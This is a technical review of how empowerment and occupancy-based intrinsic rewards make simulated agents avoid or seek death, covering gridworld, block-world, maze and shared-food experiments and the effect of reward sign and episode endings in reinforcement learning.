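All of these calculations treat death as a state in which nothing depends on the agent, and most treat it as one in which nothing happens, although real bodies decay. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* raises this objection to the maximum occupancy principle, a rival of empowerment.

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, proposed that agents act so as to do as many different things, and pass through as many different states, as they can over the long run. Food and safety are useful only because they let the agent carry on. The value of a state $s$ under a way of behaving $\pi$ is

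$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \big(\alpha\, H(A \mid s_t) + \beta\, H(S' \mid s_t, a_t)\big)\Big]$$

The first entropy measures how varied the agent's choice of action is. The second measures how unpredictable the next state, $S'$, remains once the agent has acted. The weight $\alpha$ is positive, and $\beta$ is zero or more. Empowerment subtracts the second entropy, whereas this formula adds it or, when $\beta = 0$, ignores it.

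Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues model death as an absorbing state with a single available action, "stay". Both entropies are then zero forever, so being dead has a value of zero. An agent that always has nine moves to choose from, with $\gamma = 0.99$, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, has a value of $\ln 9 / 0.01$, or about 220 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). They conclude that the principle has a built-in survival instinct.

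The self-preservation instinct is limited because the optimal policy gives every available action some probability, fatal ones included. In a deterministic world with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the probability of an action is proportional to $e^{\gamma V(s')}$, where $s'$ is the state it leads to. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and a state has one fatal action and some safe actions that all lead back to the same state. With eight safe actions, the agent chooses death about once in a billion steps. With two, it does so about once in a thousand steps, and with only one, about once in six. The agent therefore tends to die sooner when it has fewer safe actions. A greedy empowerment maximiser never takes the fatal action in any of these cases, because its one-step empowerment is 1 bit in the current state and zero after death.

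In their experiments, the agents mostly stayed alive because they had enough to do. One lived on a grid of four rooms with a food source in each. It had up to 100 units of energy, used one per step and died when it ran out. It wandered through all four rooms when well fed and went almost straight to food when its energy was low. An agent that moved at random starved before it had seen much of the grid. In another grid world, a "mouse" with a single food source often led a "cat" around an obstacle to lure it away from the food. The mouse circled about equally often in each direction, while an agent rewarded only for staying alive went clockwise in up to 90 per cent of its circuits. A simulated four-legged robot, which died if its torso touched the ground or rose too high, learned to stand, walk and sometimes jump. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* extends the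 principle to agents that can't observe everything, and finds that they too switch between seeking food and exploring, depending on their energy and beliefs.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also ran empowerment maximisers in two of these environments. In the four rooms, an agent with a five-step horizon went back and forth between the middle of a room and the food. With a cart and pole, an agent with a three-step horizon kept the pole close to upright, while the occupancy agent swung it from side to side. They count this lack of variety against empowerment. However, they tested only greedy agents, which settle wherever empowerment peaks, so the experiment doesn't show how an agent that summed its empowerment over time would behave. Keeping the pole upright is also safer for survival, as they observe of the agent rewarded for staying alive.

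The four-room world also had distinguishable deaths, because an agent's state included its position as well as its energy. An agent with two units of energy in the middle of a room is doomed, because its energy would run out just as it reached the food. But it can die in any of the room's 25 cells, which gives it 4.64 bits of five-step empowerment. With one unit left, it can die in any of nine cells and has 3.17 bits. Empowerment still falls as the energy runs out, because an agent with less energy can't get as far, which helps to explain why the agent went for food. If all deaths gave the same reading, empowerment would be zero in both cases.

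*Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* argues that treating death as a state without entropy is plausible only in toy models. When a real agent dies, the boundary between it and its surroundings breaks down, and entropy rises. An agent that seeks entropy should therefore be drawn to death. Suppose a dead body moves to one of 1,000 equally likely states at each step, and $\alpha = \beta = 1$. Death then yields $\ln 1000$, or 6.91 nats per step, while a life with nine available moves and predictable results yields at most 2.20. With $\beta = 0.3$, which Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues used in one experiment, death would be the better choice with about 1,500 states. A real body has vastly more possible states, although a model might not distinguish between them.

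With $\beta = 0$, the agent gets no reward for disorder, so the objection fails as it stands. Most of the published experiments use that setting, as *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* acknowledges. But the experiments with a positive $\beta$ partly support the objection. When half of the cart's track was noisy, a higher $\beta$ made the agent spend more time in that half, and for some settings this shortened its life considerably. The four-legged robot was also drawn to noise, but this had little effect on its survival.

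Even with $\beta$ set to zero, the result still depends on the assumption that a dead agent has only one action. If a dead agent could still choose among nine actions that did nothing, being dead would be worth the same 220 nats as a life with nine free moves. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues found a related failure when they rewarded an agent for choosing evenly among its available actions. A dead agent with one action does that perfectly, so the agent was indifferent to death and died very quickly.

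Empowerment avoids both problems. Nine actions that do nothing give zero bits of empowerment, and so does disorder the agent can't influence, as in the storm. If the agent could influence how its body decayed and sense the result, decay would be another case of distinguishable deaths.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues point out that a negative $\beta$ turns the occupancy formula into an approximation of empowerment, as does *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*. The approximation is poor when it comes to death. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = -1$, a disordered death earns $-6.91$ nats per step, which the agent would avoid. But an orderly death earns zero, and a life in which each of nine actions has 20 equally likely results earns at most $2.20 - 3.00 = -0.80$, so the agent would prefer an orderly death to that life. A true empowerment maximiser would never have this preference,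 since empowerment can't fall below zero.

The objection also raises a question about empowerment. A channel needs an action at one end and a sensor at the other, and a body that has fallen apart has neither. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* argues that occupancy agents survive only because their designers have already separated the agent from its environment, and empowerment relies on the same separation. The natural value for the channel's capacity after death is zero, whether the channel no longer exists or carries nothing. But to produce that value, the agent's forward model must predict some sensor reading for every course of action that destroys the agent, and after the destruction that reading must no longer depend on what the agent does.

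## Artificial-life experiments in which agents keep themselves alive

In an artificial-life experiment, the researcher decides what happens to an agent when it dies. Usually it can no longer move, and its forward model predicts this correctly. In several such experiments, agents have stayed alive without being told to or rewarded for it. The simplest example is pole balancing, where the agent keeps the pole upright only to maintain control over it. But the agent doesn't die when the pole falls, so worlds with lethal hazards provide better evidence of self-preservation.

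### A world made of blocks

Salge and colleagues ran three experiments in a simulated world inspired by the computer game Minecraft. The world is a three-dimensional grid whose cells are empty or hold a block of earth. On each turn, the agent takes one of twelve actions. Four move it north, south, east or west, and it climbs if a single block is in its way. Six more each target one neighbouring cell, including those above and below. The agent takes the block from that cell if its hands are empty, or puts a block there if it is carrying one. The last two actions are doing nothing and destroying the block it carries. The agent falls if nothing is beneath it, but blocks of earth stay in place without support.

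The agent was greedy and had a 15-step horizon. Calculating its empowerment exactly in a single state would have required covering $12^{15}$ (about 15 quadrillion) action sequences, so the program instead tried 1,000 random sequences and counted the different locations where the agent ended up.

Such a sample often misses places that few sequences reach. It almost always finds a location that one sequence in 100 reaches, but has only about a 10 per cent chance of finding one that one in 10,000 reaches. Salge and colleagues saw two advantages in this. The randomness helps the agent leave situations where exact scores would always keep it in place. The agent also comes to favour places it can reach in many ways, which are harder to lose.

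The sampling probably also made the agent safer, because the sampled estimate depends on how many of the agent's possible action sequences are fatal, and exact empowerment does not. Suppose an agent can reach 60 safe locations, all equally easily, and one location where it would die. The exact count is 61 however many sequences are fatal. With 1,000 samples, the expected count is about 50 if 90 per cent of the sequences are fatal, and about 10 if 99 per cent are. The estimate therefore falls as more sequences become fatal, even while a careful agent could still reach every location. An agent that used exact empowerment might have reacted to danger later.

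The agent also changed its surroundings when nothing threatened it. In the first experiment, which had no lava, it usually dug down and used the blocks to build staircases to the upper levels. In a typical run, its estimated empowerment rose until about turn 700. A version that could fly dug out the middle of the world and destroyed the earth blocks, which only got in its way. So some of the digging and building in the later experiments would have happened even without danger.

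### The bridge

The second experiment added lava. The agent dies if lava is in any of the six cells that touch its own, and its move commands have no effect after it dies. Lava flows down if the cell below it is empty, and sideways into empty cells if there is earth below. The world was 5 by 6 cells and 5 cells high. A stream of lava, held in by earth on both sides, divided it into two parts, and the agent started on the smaller one.

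The agent usually took a block of earth from one cell back from the lava, placed it over the middle of the stream and crossed to the larger part. It never touched the lava, and it usually left the blocks that held the lava in alone. Nearly all the agents built a bridge straight away, but their behaviour varied much more after that. Salge and colleagues suggest that this is because no later structure offered such a large gain.

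The agent compared only the states one step ahead, though to an observer it seems to have planned the bridge. Salge and colleagues explain that each step raised its empowerment. Picking up a block gave it more options, and placing the block over the lava gave it still more.

Sampling probably strengthened this effect. Suppose that crossing took four particular actions in a row. Of 1,000 random sequences, only 0.05 on average would begin with those four actions. After the agent had taken the first action, about 0.6 would begin with the remaining three. The number would rise to about 7 after the second action and about 83 after the third. The real numbers would be higher, because there are many ways to cross, but the pattern is the same. The far side counts for more as the agent makes progress, even if it was within 15 steps from the start.

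The bridge is mixed evidence for self-preservation. The agent was already safe because the lava was contained, so it could have stayed where it was if it cared only about survival. Instead, it went up to the lava to gain more room. The crossing carried no risk, because the agent's model was exact and the world was deterministic. If the crossing had been risky, a greedy agent would have accepted some chance of death for the extra space, as in the earlier calculation with 4 and 5 bits.

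### Lava that spreads

In the third experiment, the agent had to act to survive. The surface measured 8 by 3 cells, with four layers of earth below. The agent started in one corner, and a block of lava sat on the ground in another. The uncontained lava spread to neighbouring cells every fifth turn and would reach a motionless agent within about 45 turns.

Salge and colleagues watched about 50 trials, and no agent died. The agents found three main solutions:

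| Solution | What the agent did | Estimated empowerment in a typical trial |
|---|---|---|
| Island (most common) | Put a block down at the level of the lava and stood on it, sometimes linking it to other blocks | Split into groups after about turn 40, with fatal actions such as stepping off scoring clearly lower |
| Cave (second most common) | Dug a hole, covered it with a block and dug tunnels | Very low when the agent dropped in at about turn 40, then much higher as the tunnels grew |
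| Dam | Added or removed blocks to complete a barrier | Stable from about turn 30, with low scores for actions that would damage the barrier |

The dam relied on the rule that lava doesn't flow sideways if there is more lava directly below it, so a hole one block deep could stop the flow. Agents usually found this solution only if they had already placed some blocks for other reasons.

For three trials, Salge and colleagues plotted how many locations the agent estimated it could reach after each possible action. Early on, the lava was far away and would spread only three times within the 15-step horizon. The estimates were all between 55 and 65, a difference of less than a quarter of a bit, so sampling error could easily change which action ranked highest. From about turn 10, the estimates fell because the lava was taking up space. Fatal actions had clearly lower estimates only once the lava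 was close enough for a single step to kill the agent. In the cave, for example, removing a ceiling block would have let the lava in, and the estimate for that action was zero. By then, the differences were too large for sampling error to obscure.

The agent therefore spent the first turns moving about, digging and placing blocks, and dealt with the lava only when it was losing space. This was soon enough because an island takes only a few turns to build. If the only escape had taken 20 turns, an agent with a 15-step horizon might well have started too late.

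Some of the islands were a single block, and the agent on top did nothing. An agent with empty hands on such an island can stay where it is, step off any of the four sides or dig away the block beneath it, and everything except staying is fatal. Deaths in different places count as different results, so the agent has six possible locations, five of them fatal, and about 2.6 bits of empowerment. After any of those deaths it would have zero bits, so it stays where it is to preserve its options.

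### What a penalty for death would have done

The agent survived all 50 trials, but that is compatible with a true death rate of up to about 6 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Salge and colleagues give no survival rate for an agent that acts at random, or for one that looks equally far ahead and receives a penalty for dying. Survival wasn't automatic, because doing nothing would have been fatal. But the agent had a perfect model of the lava, and the results don't show how much of its success came from empowerment rather than from seeing 15 steps ahead.

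Salge and colleagues assume that a reinforcement learner with a large penalty for touching lava would also avoid it. But they claim that it would do only that, while their own agent also dug tunnels to move around in and built bridges between islands. A designer could add rewards for digging and building, but would need a separate one for each behaviour.

This argument is convincing for the bridge across the stream, because the agent was safe without building anything and a penalty for death would have given it no reason to cross. It is also convincing for the tunnels, since a sealed hole would have been enough to keep the agent alive. It is much weaker for the islands and the dams. Standing still was fatal in that world, so an agent penalized for dying, with the same foresight, would also have had to build, dig or block the lava. Salge and colleagues didn't run such an agent, so these claims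 about its behavior are all predictions.

They also concede that a real animal would be more likely to avoid lava because of pain than because of limited future options. They think empowerment's advantage lies in new situations, for which evolution hasn't prepared a specific reflex. In their experiments, though, the agent never faced a situation that was new to its model.

The agents in the block world only had to save themselves. This was not the case in two later systems, a game companion that saves itself before its player and a robot with a safety shutdown zone.

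### A player hunted by ghosts

*Self-Motivated Composition of Strategic Action Policies* (Anthony, 2017) describes a maze-game experiment that included the kind of comparison the lava experiments lacked. The game is modelled on Pac-Man, without the pills and points, and three ghosts hunt the player. The score is the number of turns the player survives, but the player receives no reward for it. After each of the player's moves, every ghost takes the shortest route to the player's new position. Ghosts that followed one another would be easy to escape, so the program adds eight steps to the length of any route that already has a ghost on it, which makes the ghosts close in from several sides.

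The game has no special state for death. A caught player can still see the maze but can't move, so its empowerment drops to zero. The player knows how the ghosts choose their routes, but they choose at random between equally short ones, so the player samples four possible outcomes for each of its moves.

Anthony's player had a two-part horizon. For every sequence of $n$ moves, it considered everything it could do in the next $m$ moves. It then chose the sequence that contributed most to its empowerment over all $n+m$ steps. Anthony tested every combination of $n$ from 1 to 4 and $m$ from 0 to 4, running 100 games per combination from each of three starting positions, or 6,000 games in all.

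When $m$ was 0, the player didn't avoid the ghosts, which caught it easily however large $n$ was. With $m = 1$ it survived longer, and each further increase in $m$ helped. Once $m$ was above zero, a larger $n$ generally helped too, although the gains levelled off. From one starting position, the player needed a combined horizon of three or four steps to survive. The results for $n = 2$ were better than this pattern suggests, apparently because of the maze layout around one of the starting positions.

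With $m = 0$, the player chose its moves by how much they contributed to its empowerment at that moment. Being caught in a particular place counted as a distinct outcome, so a route into a ghost could contribute as much as a route to an open corridor. Anthony describes $m = 0$ as equivalent to standard empowerment. The quantity is the same, but agents usually act on it differently. A greedy empowerment maximiser scores the state that each move leads to, so it would give a fatal move zero. Calculating empowerment is therefore not enough to keep an agent alive.

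Surprisingly, the players that survived often moved back and forth between two cells until a ghost came up directly behind them, and then kept it there, which gamers call kiting. A ghost directly behind the player is completely predictable, which reduces the player's uncertainty about the future. The player can also choose to be caught at any moment, which Anthony lists as one of the reasons for the behaviour. The player didn't do this when other ghosts were near enough to surround it. Like the agent in the corridor that moved away from the far wall and towards the pit, it gained empowerment by staying where it could easily die.

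### Three agents and too little food

In the lava and ghost worlds, an agent that acts well can usually survive for a while. *Effects of Anticipation in Individually Motivated Behaviour on Survival and Control* (Guckelsberger and Polani, 2014) studies agents that may be bound to die whatever they do. Three identical agents share a supply of food that can hold at most 12 units. Each agent is satisfied, in need or dead, and on its turn it can eat or do nothing. A meal uses two units and leaves the agent satisfied. If it doesn't eat, a satisfied agent falls into need and an agent in need dies. All three start in need, so to survive, each must eat on its first turn and then at least every second round.

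The agents take turns for eight rounds. Each senses its own condition and the amount of food, but not the other agents, and follows the greedy rule. Guckelsberger and Polani varied how far ahead the agents looked, up to ten rounds, and how scarce the food was. Scarcity is 0 when there are 48 units of food, exactly enough for three agents to eat every round, and 1 when there is no food.

To look ahead, an agent has to assume something about the other two. In one version, it starts by assuming that they are greedy and eat at every opportunity. In the other, it assumes that they are frugal and eat only every second round, which it represents as a 50 per cent chance of eating each time. When events contradict the assumption, the agent adjusts it slowly. The assumption had a large effect on behaviour:

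| Scarcity | Agents that assume greedy others | Agents that assume frugal others |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Eat, and prefer a low supply | Mostly eat, but become indifferent when the supply is high |
| 0.25 | Prefer a high supply | Eat when there is plenty and save when the supply runs low |
| 0.75 | Often indifferent between living and dying | Save from the start if they look more than three rounds ahead |

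The preference for a low supply comes from the 12-unit limit. When food is plentiful and the others eat every round, the agent can keep the supply steady by eating or let it rise by not eating. A low supply has more room to rise, so more outcomes are possible. Guckelsberger and Polani call this strategy risk-seeking, because the agent could go hungry if the others ate more than it expected. When food is slightly scarce, the supply tends to fall and can't recover, so the agent prefers a high supply, which gives it more options.

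At a scarcity of 0.75, agents that assumed greedy others sometimes behaved in a way that Guckelsberger and Polani call suicidal. Suppose that, under their rules, an agent in need looks one round ahead when six units are left and no more will grow. If it eats, it expects the other two agents to take the remaining four units. It will then be satisfied but unable to eat, so nothing it does in the next round will matter and its empowerment is zero. If it doesn't eat, it dies at once, and its empowerment is also zero. Because the two actions tie, it chooses at random, even though eating would keep it alive for two more rounds. This is the problem of an agent whose horizon extends past its certain death, and here a horizon of one round was enough to cause it.

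Agents that assumed the others were frugal had less of this problem. Under that assumption, there was a small chance that the others would leave some food, so living usually scored slightly higher than dying, as in the example of paralysis that might lift. With a horizon of six rounds and a scarcity of 0.75, the highest empowerment in any state was zero under the greedy assumption and 0.64 bits under the frugal one.

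Guckelsberger and Polani then measured how many agents were alive at the end of 21,600 simulations with different levels of scarcity and horizons of up to eight rounds. After all eight rounds, it made little difference whether agents assumed that others were frugal. After four rounds, agents that assumed this had survived much more often when food was very scarce. At a scarcity of 0.75, all of these agents were still alive, even with a horizon of one round.

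That last result makes frugality look more useful than it is. At this level of scarcity, the agents start with 12 units of food, enough for six meals, and none grows back. Three agents that eat every round finish the food in the second round and die in the fourth, while three that eat every second round finish it in the third and die in the fifth. When survivors are counted after the fourth round, all of the frugal agents are alive and all of the greedy ones are dead, but the frugal agents live only one round longer.

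In Guckelsberger and Polani's simulations, agents that looked further ahead didn't always do better, because they could conclude too early that their situation was hopeless. Guckelsberger and Polani recommend matching the horizon to how long the agent could possibly survive, and suggest that shorter horizons might sometimes help. They also write that the agents' strategies are what one would expect from rational individuals with a dedicated measure of utility. But they didn't simulate agents with such a measure, so the simulations don't show whether a simple preference for staying alive would have done as well or better.

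### Bodies that need energy

Hunger in that study changes suddenly from one condition to the next. Ringstrom's *Reward Is Not Necessary* (2022) models the body in more detail. It describes a Self-Preserving Agent, which has physiological states as well as a position in the world, and whose body can become trapped in an absorbing state. The agent searches for plans that reach distant states and times, and chooses among them by how much they would increase its empowerment. It gets no reward for food and no penalty for death. If a plan traps the body, the agent loses whatever it could otherwise have done with it, so it has a reason to look after its body. Because it evaluates whole plans, it is also less likely than a greedy agent to wander out of range of something it will need later.

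*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, a research agenda from September 2026, uses energy to address a different problem, which is that an empowerment maximiser may get stuck with anything that is easy to control and has many states, such as a switch with a lot of settings. The agenda compares this to computer game addiction and argues that an artificial agent, like an addict, should have to stop and eat. The energy costs and loss of control described earlier would force the agent to leave the object from time to time. The agenda predicts a cycle like that of a living organism, in which the agent forages, plays or acts, returns to its base and starts again.

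To test the prediction, it proposes a world of predators and prey in which an agent's energy $e_t$ and the effect of its action $a_t$ follow

$$e_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}\big(e_t - c(a_t) + \mathrm{food}_t,\; 0,\; e_{\max}\big), \qquad a_{\text{effective}} = m(e_t)\, a_t + \sigma(e_t)\, \epsilon_t$$

Here $c(a_t)$ is the energy the action uses, and "clip" keeps the agent's energy between zero and its maximum. As energy falls, the factor $m$ makes actions weaker and $\sigma$ makes them less precise; $\epsilon_t$ is random noise. The agenda suggests $m(e) = \max(e, m_{\min})$ and $\sigma(e) = \min(\sigma_{\max}, -\ln(e/e_{\max}))$. Catching prey raises the agent's energy but gives it no reward.

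With these functions, an agent would lose control very early. Suppose full energy is 1, actions have an average power of 1, and the agent's sensor adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The standard formula for a channel with normally distributed noise then gives a one-step empowerment of 3.3 bits at full energy, 2.7 bits at 90 per cent and only 0.3 bits at 50 per cent, unless $\sigma_{\max}$ caps the noise first. Such an agent would have a reason to look for food long before it was in danger, and might stay close to its food all the time instead of going out and coming back. Whether the predicted cycle appears could therefore depend on how steeply the designer makes control fall with energy.

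Agents in the proposed world also can't die of hunger. At zero energy, an action still has strength $m_{\min}$, and the noise can't exceed $\sigma_{\max}$. If $m_{\min}$ is above zero, a starving agent keeps a little empowerment and recovers if it finds food. The experiment would therefore test whether an agent keeps its energy up, but not whether it avoids an absorbing state.

One useful comparison in the plan is with an agent whose energy has no effect on its actions. If it hunted just as much, the energy rule wouldn't explain the hunting. Another is between food that stays in one place and prey that tries to escape, because an agent might follow prey for reasons unrelated to energy. The plan also includes measuring how much time the agent spends on toys and how low its energy falls before it sets off towards prey.

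Nobody has reported a test of the prediction in this world. The agenda contains no results and says that code will follow as the experiments are developed. The closest evidence comes from the four-room world of Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, where a greedy empowerment maximiser went back and forth between the middle of a room and its food. That resembles the predicted cycle, but the agent had no toy to distract it, and its control didn't weaken until its energy ran out.

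## Episode endings in reinforcement learning and the sign of the reward

In the block world, a dead agent stayed where it was, and its forward model predicted that its moves would fail. In reinforcement learning, the training program usually ends the episode when the agent dies and starts another, so there is no dead agent whose empowerment could be calculated. The program instead sets the value after death to zero by convention, and the agent avoids death only if being alive earns it more than zero.

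### Adding and subtracting constants

Let $e_t$ be the agent's empowerment at step $t$, used as its reward, and suppose that its life lasts $T$ steps. It collects

$$G_T = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t e_t$$

No term is negative, so extending a given life by one step never lowers the total. The agent can still prefer a shorter life to a different, longer one. With $\gamma = 0.5$, two steps at 5 bits followed by death are worth 7.5, while an endless life at 3 bits is worth 6.

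Suppose an agent has 2 bits of empowerment at every step, a discount factor of 0.9, and the ability to end the episode at any time.

| Reward | Live forever | End the episode at once | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 20 | 0 | Live |
| Empowerment minus 3, while alive | −10 | 0 | End |
| Empowerment minus 3, also after death | −10 | −30 | Live |

Subtracting a constant $c$ from the reward at every living step lowers the discounted total by $c(1-\gamma^T)/(1-\gamma)$, where $T$ is the number of steps the agent lives. If episodes can't end, this amount is the same whatever the agent does, so its behaviour doesn't change. If episodes can end, the agent can reduce the amount subtracted by dying sooner, and this agent does so once $c$ exceeds 2 bits. A programmer might subtract a constant for ordinary reasons, such as centring the rewards on their average or penalising the agent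 for taking time.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved the general result for AIXI, a theoretical agent that can learn any computable environment. AIXI's model may give all possible next observations a total probability of less than 1. Martin et al. interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies, after which it sees and does nothing. They show that death in this sense has the same value as entering an absorbing state where the reward is always zero, since an observation that never comes adds nothing to the expected total reward.

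Two theorems follow for a version of the agent that knows its environment. If no reward is negative, the agent never takes an action that is certain to kill it at once, provided some other action has a value above zero. If all rewards are negative, the agent takes an action that is certain to kill it at once whenever one exists. Death is therefore the worst outcome when rewards run from 0 to 1 and the best when they run from −1 to 0, although the two scales differ only by a constant. A designer can prevent this reversal by giving death an explicit reward and shifting it by the same constant as the others.

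Exact empowerment meets the conditions of the first theorem, because it lies between zero and the logarithm of the number of action sequences. Neither theorem covers an agent whose rewards can be either positive or negative. Such an agent prefers to end the episode whenever it expects its remaining rewards to total less than zero.

Martin and colleagues also found that AIXI grows more confident that its world is safe each time it survives a risk, and the only evidence to the contrary would be its own death. Training in episodes removes this problem, because the program keeps the records of fatal episodes and the next agent learns from them. An agent could learn about the pit in the middle of the corridor by falling into it repeatedly during training.

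### When estimates of empowerment fall below zero

An agent that sees the world through a camera can't list every action sequence and every result, so it has to estimate its empowerment. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, did this with a decoder, a neural network that looks at the states before and after a sequence of actions and guesses what the actions were. If $q(a \mid s', s)$ is the probability the decoder gives to the true sequence, then

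$$I(A;S' \mid s) \;\ge\; H(A \mid s) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(a \mid s', s)\big]$$

The right-hand side equals the true mutual information minus a measure of the decoder's error, so the estimate is exact when the decoder is perfect. A bad decoder can make the estimate negative, even though mutual information is never negative.

Suppose an agent has four actions with four different results, and uses them equally often. The true value is 2 bits. If the decoder ignores what it sees and gives each action a probability of 25 per cent, the estimate is 0. If it still ignores what it sees but gives one action 97 per cent and the others 1 per cent each, the estimate is −2.99 bits. With a discount factor of 0.9, an endless life then seems to be worth about −30, so the agent would rather end the episode. Training the decoder eventually corrects the estimate, but this could take a long time if the agent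 has learned to end its episodes early, because the decoder then has little to train on.

A greedy agent is less vulnerable. If the same decoder scores both living and dead states, a constant error shifts both scores equally and leaves their ranking unchanged. In the example, the bad decoder would also give a dead state −2.99 bits, so the agent would be indifferent to death but not drawn to it. The reversal occurs only when a living state has a negative estimate and the program fixes the value of the ending at zero.

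A negative reward on a single step does no harm if the average is positive. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* gives the reward for one step as $\log q(a \mid s, s') - \log \pi(a \mid s)$, where $\pi$ is the agent's policy. For the switch and the lamp that fails to follow it one time in ten, a perfect decoder gives 0.85 bits when the lamp follows the switch and −2.32 bits when it doesn't. The average is 0.53 bits.

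The agenda also describes a variant whose average can be negative even with a perfect decoder. Suppose a dealer shows a robot a red or black card, the robot copies the colour with a gesture, and the dealer takes the card away. The variant measures how freely the robot chose its gesture given what it had just seen, which is zero here because the card determined the gesture. Nothing left on the table reveals the gesture, so the decoder can only guess, which subtracts 1 bit and makes the total −1 bit. The robot could raise the total to zero by gesturing at random, but ending the episode would also score zero.

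### A constant that keeps the agent alive

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, dealt with the sign of the reward explicitly. In their method, known as DIAYN, the program picks one of $N$ skills at random at the start of each episode, and the agent acts on that skill throughout. A second network, the discriminator, tries to identify the skill $z$ from each state the agent visits. The reward is

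$$r_z(s) = \log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)$$

One can interpret this as the empowerment of a higher-level agent whose actions are skills, although DIAYN fixes the probabilities $p(z)$ instead of optimizing them.

When all $N$ skills are equally likely, the second term adds a constant, $\log N$, which the agent can't influence. Without it, an optimal agent would end the episode as soon as possible, because the rest of the reward is the logarithm of a probability, which is never above zero. With 50 skills, the constant is 3.91 nats. If the discriminator assigns 50 per cent probability to the agent's actual skill, the agent earns 3.22 nats per step with the constant and −0.69 without it.

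Eysenbach and colleagues give a second reason for keeping the constant. If every skill eventually leads to an absorbing state, such as one where all the agent's sensors are broken, the discriminator can then only guess, and its term is $\log(1/N)$ at every later step. In practice, the program restarts the episode instead of letting it run forever. The constant corrects for this by raising the value of the absorbing state to zero, which is what the agent receives after an episode ends.

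The constant guarantees a reward of zero or more only if the discriminator does at least as well as chance in every state, which it may not do early in training. If it gives the true skill a probability of 1 per cent, the reward is −0.69 nats even with the constant. DIAYN also adds a bonus for varied actions, equal to 0.1 times their entropy, which can be negative because the actions are continuous. For a robot with eight joints, each receiving normally distributed commands with a standard deviation of 0.1, the bonus is −0.71 nats per step. That could outweigh the skill reward in states where the discriminator does little better than chance.

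Eysenbach and colleagues say that a designer can remove the constant in tasks that the agent should finish quickly. Their example is mountain car, a standard task in which the episode ends when a car gets to the top of a hill. An episode can therefore end in success as well as death, and a reward for empowerment alone doesn't distinguish between the two.

In *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, Leibfried, Pascual-Diaz and Grau-Moya (2019) show this effect in a 16-by-16 grid with two rooms and a goal in one corner. When the agent maximises only the discounted sum of its one-step empowerment, the goal has a low value because reaching it ends the episode. The task reward is +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for each step, which makes ending the episode attractive. If the task reward has weight $\alpha$ and empowerment $e_t$ has weight $\beta$,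 each step that doesn't end the episode is worth $\beta e_t - \alpha$, and the sign of this value depends on the weights. An agent with too much weight on empowerment would avoid the goal, as it avoids a pit, because reaching either one ends the episode.

Leibfried and colleagues also added a learned empowerment reward to a standard algorithm for controlling simulated robots. It improved learning for a one-legged hopper and a humanoid, but didn't help consistently on other tasks. They limited each empowerment reward to between −20 and 20, which still allows strongly negative values. Both robots' episodes normally end when they fall, so this is one of the closer tests of an empowerment reward with real terminations. But the results don't show whether empowerment made the robots more careful, because the robots also received the task reward, and the paper reports task scores, not how long they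 stayed up.

### Fear of the clock

Most training programs also stop an episode after a fixed number of steps. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a widely used software interface for reinforcement learning, separates this truncation from termination because the learning algorithm has to handle them differently. An agent usually learns the value of a state, $V(s)$, by moving its estimate towards a target,

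$$y = r + \gamma\,(1-d)\,V(s')$$

where $d$ is 1 if the episode has terminated and 0 otherwise. Using the estimated value of the next state in this way is called bootstrapping. After a death, $d = 1$ is correct because nothing more will come. After a truncation, the agent could have carried on, so $d$ should be 0.

If the program sets $d = 1$ at the time limit, the agent learns to treat the places where time runs out as deadly. Suppose that episodes last 50 steps and the agent always spends the last five in a distant hall, where it has 5 bits of empowerment. With a discount factor of 0.99, the hall has a value of 500. But one in five of the agent's steps there seems to be fatal, so it learns a value of $5/(1 - 0.99 \times 0.8)$, or about 24. It would prefer a cupboard with 1 bit of empowerment, which it would value at 100 if time had never run out there. With negative rewards, the agent would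 instead be drawn to the places where time runs out.

The correction is to keep bootstrapping from the last state when an episode reaches its time limit. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) tested this in a grid world with two goals. An agent that instead treated the time limit as a termination failed to learn the policy that is best when time is unlimited. Its estimates included some information about cells too far away to reach in one episode, but not enough. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) found that the correction significantly improved the training of simulated walking robots. The gains were largest for a four-legged robot called Ant and a two-legged one called HalfCheetah, which reach the 1,000-step limit more often than the others. These experiments used ordinary task rewards, but the correction doesn't depend on where the reward comes from.

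The opposite mistake is to treat a real death as a truncation. The target then includes an estimated value for the dead state. No step starts from that state, so training never corrects the estimate, and a neural network will probably give it a value close to that of similar living states. For example, it might give a robot lying on the floor almost as high a value as one about to fall, which would largely remove the robot's aversion to falling.

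Some deadlines are part of the task. In *Gymnasium*'s example, a racing agent whose episode terminates after a set number of laps should plan for exactly that number, while one whose episode is truncated should drive as if the race will continue. An agent with a deadline that is part of the task needs to observe how much time remains, because the same position is worth less with three steps left than with 300. If the agent's forward model predicts a blank reading once time is up, its empowerment also drops to zero when the deadline comes within its horizon, as it did for the agent too far from its charger.

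In 2026, *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* called it standard practice to bootstrap at time limits but not at true terminations.

*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also includes a form of partial death. When the agent breaks a safety rule, the simulation continues, but the algorithm multiplies the value of everything that follows by $\exp(-\lambda c)$, where $c$ is the size of the violation and $\lambda$ sets the severity of the penalty. If $\lambda c = 0.5$, the future counts for 61 per cent of its former value. This deters the agent only if its future is worth more than zero, since an agent that expected negative rewards would gain by breaking the rule.

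### Resets

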